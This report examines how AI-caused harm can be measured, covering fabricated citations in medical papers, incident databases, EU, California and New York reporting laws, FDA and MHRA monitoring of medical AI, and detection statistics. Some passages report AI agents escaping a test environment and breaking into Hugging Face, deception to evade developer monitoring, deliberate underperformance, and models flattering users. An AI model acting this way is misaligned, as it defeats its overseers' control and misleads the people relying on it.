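In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times as high as in 2023. Review articles, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

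The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, which employs one of the letter's authors. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406. That is probably a typo with two digits swapped, since *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) also gives 4,046.

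The results of the two audits differ by much more. Zhao's team estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Even in early 2026, Topaz's Lancet audit found that about 0.014% of the references it checked were fabricated, roughly a twentieth of Zhao's 0.27%.

Both audits could be right. The Lancet audit could verify 97.1 million of 125.6 million references and left out the other 23%, mostly because they had no usable identifier. An invented paper has no genuine identifier, so most invented references may be among those left out. If 0.27% of all references were invented and nearly all of them were in the excluded group, they would make up about 1.2% of it, which is plausible. But the Lancet team only tested how many of its flagged references were fabricated and did not estimate how many it had missed, as Practical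 Neurology notes. The true number therefore remains very uncertain, although both audits show a steep rise that began in mid-2024.

### Objections to the audit

Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. She said confidence in the findings depends on how the team designed and tested the AI system, which it had validated on 500 records.

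Her concern matters more for the total than for the trend. Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91%. If that means 9% of the flagged references were not fabricated, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. Spread evenly over 2.5 million papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers to the count. Removing them would take a large part off the 2023 figure of about 4 per 10,000 but barely change the early 2026 figure of 56.9, so the rise would look steeper. False alarms could explain the rise only if the system had been far worse at judging recent papers.

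Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis simplistic because it counts every invented reference equally. An invented source for a drug's dose could mislead a doctor, while one attached to a remark that cancer is common probably would not. About 91% of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and nobody has established how many of those references mattered to the papers' arguments. The audit therefore measures how often authors failed to check their references, but not how much harm followed.

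Hosseini's other, more serious objection is that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. He says researchers are far from being able even to detect such flaws. Zhao and colleagues largely agree, and describe citations of real papers for claims those papers do not make as both more common and harder to find than invented ones. Matching titles would count all these references as correct.

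### What publishers did

At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Many of those papers were only months old, so retractions would have been rare even if publishers had been diligent. But corrections are quicker than retractions, and the proportion is so high that most publishers had probably not looked.

Journals and publishers respond differently to complaints. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial from May after the journal's own editors could not explain its false references. A Springer Nature journal published a paper in November 2025 that cited a non-existent article by a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Readers on PubPeer soon pointed out five apparently invented references, but a year later the journal had not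 updated the paper.

Editors also disagree about the remedy. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that publishers should retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, as in one article where 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and would correct the other papers. If publishers followed Bauchner and Rivara, retractions would rise sharply even if research had not become any worse.

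### From ChatGPT to the estimates

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Unmatched references start to rise in Zhao's data, while Topaz's rate stays flat |
| Mid-2024 | The steepest rise begins in both |
| August 2025 | Zhao's data end |
| February 2026 | Topaz's data end |
| May 2026 | Both teams' estimates are public |

Topaz attributes part of the gap between ChatGPT's release and the mid-2024 rise to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers take from submission to publication. This delay cannot explain the whole gap, because preprints appear much faster and the steepest rise in their invented references began at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when AI products started to search the web and assemble reference lists for their users. If so, a change in what people asked AI to do triggered the rise, and the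 models need not have become less accurate. Neither audit can test this, because papers do not record which AI system supplied a reference.

The estimates were published almost two years after the steep rise began. The median retraction takes about as long, even though the reference lists were public all along. Most of the delay arose because no one was running the comparison routinely. There were smaller warnings before the estimates. Tay cites a January 2026 study that found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences, almost all from 2025.

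### Why references are unusually easy to check

Software that is unreliable on single references can still measure a change in the total number of invented ones. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At arXiv's estimated rate, 10,000 references would include about 39 invented ones. If the tool performed as it did in that small test, it would flag nearly all of them, along with about 5,000 genuine references, and an editor would soon stop reading its warnings. But if it wrongly flagged the same share of genuine references every year, those errors would cancel out in a comparison between years.

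This works because references have properties that most AI output lacks. Every paper lists them in a similar form, so the denominator is known. Independent indexes show whether a cited work exists, without an expert's judgment. Careful authors almost never invent a source, so the baseline is mostly technical failures. Researchers can estimate that baseline from years of papers written before chatbots, without knowing who used AI. For a summary of forty contracts, no public index lists what each clause means, and nobody kept comparable records of the mistakes people used to make in such summaries.

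This signal may also be weakening. Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers found the newest models hardly ever invent references but had become more inclined to flatter their users. A fall in invented references would be an improvement in that one error, but the misuse of real papers could become more common at the same time.

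## Incident databases and clusters of reports

Researchers could count invented references because every paper lists its sources, but most AI failures leave no such list. The closest thing to a public record of these failures is an incident database, which collects cases in which an AI system allegedly did harm. Most of the cases come from the press.

### How the databases gather cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-governmental project that accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that scans reputable news media. Software summarises the coverage and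 labels an event an incident if harm has occurred, or a hazard if it might.

Both collections depend on someone noticing a failure, blaming AI for it and finding it interesting enough to write about. A firm that loses a small sum because an AI misread a contract clause may do none of these things.

Ten articles about one crash describe a single incident. A cluster is several incidents of the same kind that occur closer together than expected from the baseline rate. From 2014 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database averaged about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month. At that rate, four or more would occur in the same month by chance only about once in 25 years, so four would be worth investigating. But if incidents became 20% more common, the database would record only about 1.4 more a year, and the yearly count typically varies by more than that by chance.

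Clusters also depend on how the analyst sorts the cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that some classification schemes sort incidents by technical cause and others by the harm done. Five payroll errors with five different causes would form a cluster under a scheme that sorts by harm but not under one that sorts by cause. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

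### Checking press reports against mandatory ones

California offers a rare chance to compare press coverage with a fuller record. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and declare their mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving cases in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months in this period, although the dates span only 74.)

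| | AI Incident Database | Mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Highest monthly count | 4 | 22 |
| Months with no cases | 54% | None |
| Dates when the pattern shifted | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

The two monthly counts barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect step. Allowing for a two-month lag in press coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, but no lag of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

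The team also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phase depended on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

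Some of this failure was unavoidable. The press record had no cases in 46 of the months, while California recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 could never match. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. Small numbers also limit the correlation. The press counts vary only slightly more than they would by chance, so the correlation could not have been much above 0.4 even if the true rates behind both records had moved together perfectly. The records also differ in scope, since the database includes cases from outside California and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

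More press coverage might therefore work better, but few kinds of AI failure get as much attention as self-driving cars, which already account for roughly a tenth of the database's reports.

Press coverage can mislead, as it did with Cruise, one of the two companies with the most reported collisions. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the mandatory record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the database's count of self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of coverage.

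### Correcting for delay, use and publicity

On average, 170 days passed between a self-driving incident and a report of it. The team's fitted distribution of these delays has a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the average. Still, recent months will always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. The team corrected for this with nowcasting, which divides a recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. If 80% should have arrived, eight recorded incidents become an estimated ten. The estimate still leaves out incidents that nobody ever reports.

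To account for growing use, the team divided the number of incidents by the miles driven. Monthly mileage was available from December 2020 to November 2024. In that period, self-driving cars covered 23.4 million miles in California and the database gained 39 cases, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Over four years, that is a fall of about 1.1, or two-thirds of the average rate.

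Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that the number of incidents is driven by growing use rather than growing danger. The evidence for a falling rate is weak, because the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274) and the mileage data cover only California, while the incidents are not limited to that state. Even so, no one could have inferred from the raw count alone that the cars might be getting safer.

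The effect of publicity is harder to remove. In a separate study of deepfakes, the team adjusted for public attention using Google searches. They made no such adjustment for self-driving cars because they reasoned that bursts of coverage after a crash are brief. The Cruise suspension suggests that even a brief burst of coverage can hide a real improvement.

### Why the researchers turn to experts

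Statistics alone could not recover the pattern in the mandatory record, so Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts decide which phase a risk is in, using the model as one of their sources. Health agencies worked in a similar way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to act on incomplete case counts.

The paper sketches how an expert might reason from press reports alone. The expert would set aside the Tesla cases, because a human was supervising the car, and use the rest to work out which companies were operating where. The expert would then identify three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and its exit in 2023.

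This is sensible, but the researchers did the reasoning themselves, in a paper that had already analysed the mandatory data, so it doesn't test expert panels. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents come mainly from changes in mileage. That may be fair for cars, but an expert who made the same assumption about contract summaries would have ruled out a decline in quality before looking for one.

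### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the true rate

No authority counts how many deepfakes people make or how many cause harm, so the researchers had nothing to check their results against. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To approximate how much people used deepfake tools, the team counted the stars (a kind of public bookmark) that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved each star's weight every two years. They then estimated each month's expected incidents from the stars, the passage of time and Google searches, and looked for lasting shifts in the gap between expected and recorded incidents.

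In their main analysis, the adjusted level rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The shift from low to high still appeared after many changes to the settings, but its date is less certain. When the team divided the same data into five periods instead of three, the jump came in January 2023, about the same time as the surge in raw counts.

Every version of the analysis relies on the same weak data, press reports and GitHub stars, so a result could hold under every change of settings and still be wrong. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period, yet the adjusted level fell almost to its historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the risk had fallen or the stars had just grown faster than the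 incident count. The labels also change with the rules used. The period since March 2022 is "endemic mitigated" under the six-phase rules but "endemic unmitigated" under a simpler set, a difference that would matter to a legislator deciding whether to act.

### What companies must report by law

California's rules for self-driving cars produced a much better record of incidents than press coverage did. Several newer laws require incident reports for AI more generally, but their reporting threshold is much higher than a collision.

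Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

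Latvia's central bank notes in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the July postponement of the high-risk rules also covers incident reports, so the duty to report incidents starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The bank still lists the official guidance on these reports as a draft.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also receive the reports on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This could help reveal clusters, because one office would see failures of the same model from across the EU.

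California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

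Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition and gives developers 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a similar one in Illinois.

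Even a conspicuous incident can fall outside these definitions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

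### Would anyone have to report a slow decline?

Suppose an update raises a model's error rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, as in the earlier example, and each error costs someone a small amount of money.

| Law | When it applies | Is the decline reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it leads to serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
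| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Now | Only if it leads to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Now | No, except perhaps if the model is deliberately deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |

The EU's high-risk rules usually cover a system that screens job applicants but not one that summarises contracts. Even for the screening system, extra mistakes that fell evenly on all applicants would probably not breach anyone's fundamental rights. If they fell mainly on one ethnic group, they might break discrimination law and become reportable. To detect that pattern, the provider would need to compare rejection rates across thousands of applicants.

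Small losses cannot be added up to meet SB 53's threshold either, because the law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through certain dangerous kinds of conduct. Its clause on deception might cover a model that secretly underperformed on purpose, if this materially increased catastrophic risk, but the developer could report the deception only after discovering it.

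All these laws rely on companies knowing about the harm. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers and the businesses using their systems may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Somebody eventually noticed those faults, but an employee who is underpaid by a few dollars may never notice the error.

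### One incident or 146,932?

A diffuse harm can still enter a database if researchers measure it and the press covers their findings. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* covers a study by Zhao and colleagues, who estimated that four archives of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The monitor files this finding as one incident, so in a simple count it has the same weight as one car crash.

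The OECD's definition allows the references to be filed together as one incident, because an incident can be a "series of events". Filing each reference separately would add more than 120 times as many entries as the AI Incident Database held in October 2025. It would also be impossible, because the study could not identify which individual references were invented. The monitor's machine-written explanation does not distinguish between the references as a group and individual references, and it describes AI's role as "direct and causal".

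A single entry cannot show whether the problem is growing. If the number of invented references doubled next year, the monitor might gain one more entry, or none if journalists had lost interest. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm that one model spreads across many people should count as one incident or many. One remedy would be to add fields to such entries for the estimated number of errors, the number of items checked, the period and the baseline. Analysts could then compare error rates over time, regardless of the number of entries.

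### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

In June 2025, a group commissioned by California's governor proposed adverse event reporting, like that for drugs, to find harms that appear only once people are using a model (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). The group argued that existing regulators might already have the powers to deal with many of these harms. SB 53 later took a narrower approach, covering only a limited set of severe events. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

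In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues outline a general system for reporting AI incidents. They favour mandatory reports from the main AI developers, who know most about how their models fail, because voluntary schemes tend to miss many events, as drug regulators have found. But a broad or vague duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports or encourage companies to do the bare minimum. The paper therefore proposes starting with mandatory reporting for a short, clearly defined list of severe events and letting anyone report lesser harms voluntarily.

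People who voluntarily report incidents need some protection. One model is the aviation scheme that NASA runs with the US aviation regulator, which protects pilots who report safety problems from civil liability and from penalties such as licence suspension. The public sees only anonymised reports. The AI Incident Database offers no formal protection of this kind.

Abraham and colleagues suggest extending the EU's reporting rules to all types of incident, with a trigger such as "any unwanted harm to legal rights" and deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity. They would also give companies legal protection or regulatory credit for disclosing near misses.

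Both plans could miss diffuse harms. Gailmard and colleagues' plan would rely on volunteers to report small losses, and they have little reason to do so. A wider duty to report would cover more of these losses, but someone would still have to recognise each one as a harm from AI. Neither plan would give a rate of harm unless companies also reported how much people used their systems. California's collision records are useful partly because the state also requires companies to report mileage. The equivalent for AI would be the number of uses of each model version, by type of task.

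Near misses could supply much more data than completed harms. A near miss might be a wrong AI-written holiday-pay formula that a payroll clerk catches before payday. The clerk still has the formula and may know which model wrote it, whereas an employee who finds the underpayment a year later probably knows neither the formula nor the model. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. Such a system would need to record how many outputs people had checked. Otherwise, if clerks stopped checking, they would also stop reporting near misses, and the AI would appear to have improved.

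### Which harms clusters can reveal

Clusters of reports are most informative when the harm is easy to notice, easy to attribute to AI, and rare enough that a few cases stand out. If three people in one month reported that the same chatbot had given them the same dangerous medical advice, an investigator could start by asking the chatbot the same question, without knowing how many people use it.

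A small rise in misread contract clauses has none of these advantages. People misread clauses too, most of the extra errors would go unreported, and the few that reached a database would look like the ones already there. Reports can still reveal a decline in quality if it has a distinctive symptom. If an update made payroll code mishandle public holidays, three or four firms might complain of the same mistake in the same week, and someone reading the complaints could spot the pattern well before the overall error rate noticeably changed.

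## Monitoring medical AI after approval

Medicine has applied drug-style monitoring to AI more directly than any other field has. Many clinical AI tools are legally medical devices, whose makers already had to report failures. The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026 (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*).

In 2021, Peter Embi proposed calling this kind of monitoring "algorithmovigilance", after pharmacovigilance, the usual term for drug safety monitoring. *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance*, by Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, proposes adapting five drug safety practices to AI but does not test them. Its comparison shows where software is harder to monitor than a drug and where it is easier.

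### Five practices from drug safety

Drug makers keep studying a medicine after it goes on sale and file periodic safety reports. Balendran and colleagues want the same for AI, with tests on later patients, at other hospitals and in other kinds of clinic. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but an AI tool's accuracy depends on the scanner, the patients and what staff do with the results. Its accuracy can change even if the software stays the same. Price gives the example of tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They became much less accurate in 2020 because the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. So a good result from one hospital in one year may not hold elsewhere or later, and each update needs a new test.

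Case reports for AI tools also need more detail than those for drugs. A drug report gives the drug, the dose and the batch. A report on an AI tool would have to include the software version, the hardware, any program that processed the data beforehand, and the events that led up to the error.

Reports on AI also need standard terms, as drug reports have in MedDRA. Two hospitals may code the same diagnosis differently, and one hospital may change its codes when it buys a new records system. Beyond diagnosis codes, AI reports need terms for models, training data and types of error, and the existing terms are coarse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted device problems using an international scheme with 27 main categories. One of them covers software, and it does not separate AI systems from ordinary programs.

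Errors in software can be easier to trace to a cause than reactions to a drug. A doctor can test whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping the drug, seeing whether the reaction goes away, and sometimes restarting it. An engineer can run the same scan through the same AI version many times without risk to the patient, then remove or replace one component at a time to find the faulty one. This works only if the hospital kept the scan and the developer kept the old version. It also shows only that the tool makes the error, not that the error changed the patient's treatment.

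The last practice is telling people what can go wrong. In Europe, the official drug summary for doctors lists side effects by frequency, from very common (at least 1 patient in 10) to very rare (fewer than 1 in 10,000). Balendran and colleagues propose a similar document for each AI tool, with separate results for different groups of patients. Such a list could become wrong as soon as the tool is updated, and it may not be accurate at every hospital.

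### What the FDA's reports contain

The FDA collects reports of device failures in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, and individual doctors and patients do not have to report anything. According to research that Price cites, manufacturers submit almost 97% of all reports.

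*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines the 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, an average of little more than one report per device.

| Device | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that identifies microbes | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Blood glucose monitor with an app | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
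| HeartFlow heart analysis | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| All others | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

The first two products account for 63% of the reports. In Babic and colleagues' breakdown by product code (the FDA's label for a type of device), the four largest codes account for 82%. Their claim that fewer than five devices account for over 98% therefore cannot be right, though Price repeats a similar figure.

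Neither product is necessarily unsafe. Their makers may just be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people use a device.

The labels on the reports don't help much either. About 91% of the reports are labeled "malfunctions", but one of these came from a user with expired test strips. Neither report of a death included any reason to blame the glucose monitor. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely has only two reports, but both describe emergency alerts that did not reach the right people, which could kill someone.

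None of the 943 reports includes the location of the event, and 32% omit the date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. Without a place or a date, an analyst cannot tell whether failures cluster at one hospital or began after an update. Reports can also be late. Price cites a study in which almost a third of reports on all kinds of device missed the deadline, most by more than half a year.

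*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than those for devices without AI that took the same route to market. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. Since more devices were recalled than had reported adverse events, at least some of the recalled devices had no such reports.

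### Why a missed diagnosis seldom names the AI

In January 2019 a patient in hospital had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure, and the case was reported to the FDA as an injury. HeartFlow investigated and found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake, so even this report does not describe a software error.

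When an AI tool contributes to a missed diagnosis, the error usually isn't traced back to the tool. Suppose the tool marks a chest scan as clear and the radiologist agrees. Two years later, another hospital finds a tumour. The doctors there have a patient to treat and little reason to look up the old scan. If they do look, they will find a report signed by the radiologist, which may not mention AI. They may also decide that the tumour was too small to see at the time.

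Even someone who knew all the facts about a missed tumour might not call it a malfunction, because a tool that finds 90% of tumours will miss one in ten when it is working as its maker promised. Babic and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the tool was wrong. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is clearly unreliable. But no one would file a case report about this, because the fault does not lie in any single case.

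### What hospitals cannot easily share

Price, a law professor, argues that many errors fall outside regular reporting. A tool may work less well for one group of patients, or it may interrupt nurses so often that they start to ignore its alerts. Neither problem counts as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Yet in research Price cites, reported problems with how people used AI devices were four times as likely to harm patients as the more common technical faults.

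A hospital that does notice such a problem has no obvious way to tell other hospitals, and it gains nothing by doing so. Insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it and richer ones may see no reason to do it. Hospitals may also lack a baseline to compare their own results against. Of the 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, fewer than a third came with separate results for men and women, and under a quarter came with results by age.

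Updates can hide a gradual decline. A developer can get a new version cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to the version on sale. But each version can be equivalent to the one before it while the latest is not equivalent to the first. If each of five updates lowered the share of tumours a tool finds by one percentage point, that share could fall from 90% to 85% without any review comparing versions more than one point apart. The FDA also now lets developers agree a plan for future changes in advance and then make those changes without a new review. This lets both repairs and mistakes reach users faster, which makes monitoring after an update more important.

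Price relies on other people's studies and does not measure how many errors go unshared, but the argument fits what Babic and colleagues found in the FDA's database. Price proposes that hospitals and developers share routine performance data, including good results, and that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid make this a condition of paying for AI. Such data would also supply the missing denominator.

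### Britain's plan for continuous monitoring

The UK has gone further towards adopting this approach. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission on medical AI in September 2025 and invited evidence that winter. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) covers 761 responses. In each main group (patients and the public, health professionals, healthcare providers, and industry), between 61% and 68% disagreed that current surveillance after approval was sufficient.

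The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical of their groups, and the figures measure opinion rather than how well surveillance works. The agreement is still striking because the same groups disagreed widely on other questions. On data privacy, 82% of patients and members of the public thought the rules were insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents. Some health professionals did not know that Yellow Card, the UK scheme for reporting suspected side effects, already covers AI devices.

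In September 2026 the Commission recommended monitoring AI devices continuously throughout their working lives and letting the public look up safety information on each one, according to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists further proposals, including regular performance reports, fines, and a process for manufacturers to report declines in a device's performance. The last proposal would matter most for diffuse harm, because a manufacturer could report a fall in accuracy before anyone identified an injured patient.

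The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). So far it has set out priorities and first steps, not a working system. The MHRA has also opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out AI devices under supervision, with a focus on surveillance (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concluded that controlled testing does not reproduce real-world performance well enough, and that developers should therefore plan monitoring from the start.

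### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening shows what continuous monitoring could look like. A screening programme invites women for a mammogram every two or three years and records every result. Some women with a clear result develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. Programmes find them by matching their own records with a cancer registry, which lists diagnoses from every hospital in the area.

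If the screening record also shows which AI version helped read each mammogram, an analyst can compare versions. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women in the year before an update and 100,000 in the year after it, then follows each group for two years.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 600 | 560 |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 240 |
| Total | 800 | 800 |
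| Share found at screening | 75% | 70% |

No radiologist noticed the 40 extra misses on the day of the mammogram, and a radiologist who read 5,000 of those mammograms would have had only about two of the misses. The programme can still count them because the cancers are later diagnosed outside screening. A woman finds a lump, a pathologist identifies the cancer, and the registry records it. No one involved has to suspect the AI or even know that the programme used it.

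The fall from 600 to 560 could mean that fewer women had cancer that year, but a rise in interval cancers at the same time suggests that the programme was missing more cancers. Many interval cancers are not mistakes, because the tumour was invisible or had not yet formed at the time of the mammogram. If the two groups of women are similar, though, such cancers should be about equally common in both, so they would not explain the difference.

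The increase of 40 is about twice what chance typically produces, so it is a signal but not yet proof. It would also be hard to attribute the increase to the new version if the women's ages or the radiologists had changed between the two years. The programme could avoid this problem by using both versions for a while and randomly assigning each woman to one of them. The result would then measure how radiologists and the AI perform together, which is what matters to patients.

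The drawback is that the follow-up takes two years, and the developer may have replaced the version by then. Slow-growing tumours might not appear until the next mammogram, so counting only interval cancers would leave out some of the misses.

### What other fields lack

A patient's identity number can link an AI result to an independent diagnosis made years later, even at a different hospital. An insurer's member number similarly links a drug to a hospital stay, but no such number links a law firm's files to its client's losses.

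Screening programmes also follow the people whom the AI cleared, whereas employers do not follow the applicants whom they reject.

Some hospital AI lacks these advantages. HTN notes that under MHRA guidance, tools that only transcribe consultations, summarise them or draft letters for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. If such a tool leaves an allergy out of a summary, no device maker has to report the omission. If the patient later reacts to a drug, the hospital will record this as a drug reaction.

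## How small a decline can be detected, and how soon

In the breast screening example, interval cancers rose from 200 to 240, about twice the difference that chance typically produces. With ten times as many women, the same 20% rise would have been about six times the typical chance difference, too large to attribute to chance. The number of recorded events is therefore the main limit on detection, and anyone planning a surveillance system can work out beforehand how many it needs.

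### How many events a comparison needs

Two groups of equal size, such as payslips from an old and a new version of some AI-written code, can be compared by counting corrections. The old version's group is expected to produce b corrections. If the new version multiplies the rate by R, its group should produce R × b, a difference of b(R − 1). Chance typically moves that difference by the square root of the sum of the two expected counts, √[b(1 + R)].

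An analyst usually wants two guarantees. If nothing has changed, there should be at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, which means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 times the typical chance movement. If the rate really has changed, there should be an 80% chance of noticing (statisticians call this 80% power), which requires the true difference to exceed that line by another 0.84. The two add up to 2.8, and setting b(R − 1) equal to 2.8 × √[b(1 + R)] gives

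b = 7.85 × (1 + R) ÷ (R − 1)²

The last column of the table uses the rate from the earlier example, in which 1% of outputs contain an error and one error in 100 gets recorded.

| Rise in the error rate | Events needed in the baseline group | Uses needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 800,000 |
| 20% | 430 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 1,650 | 16.5 million |
| 2% | 39,600 | 396 million |

Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of events needed to detect it. If years of stable records make the baseline almost certain, the analyst needs only about half as many events as otherwise, because chance then affects just one of the two counts being compared.

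Journals have retracted about 0.12% of the papers from 2021. To detect a 10% rise from that level, a study would need about 1.4 million papers in each group, enough to yield 1,650 retractions in the baseline group. Scientists published an average of 3.6 million papers a year between 1992 and 2021, so an average year's output would be enough for both groups.

### Errors that arrive together

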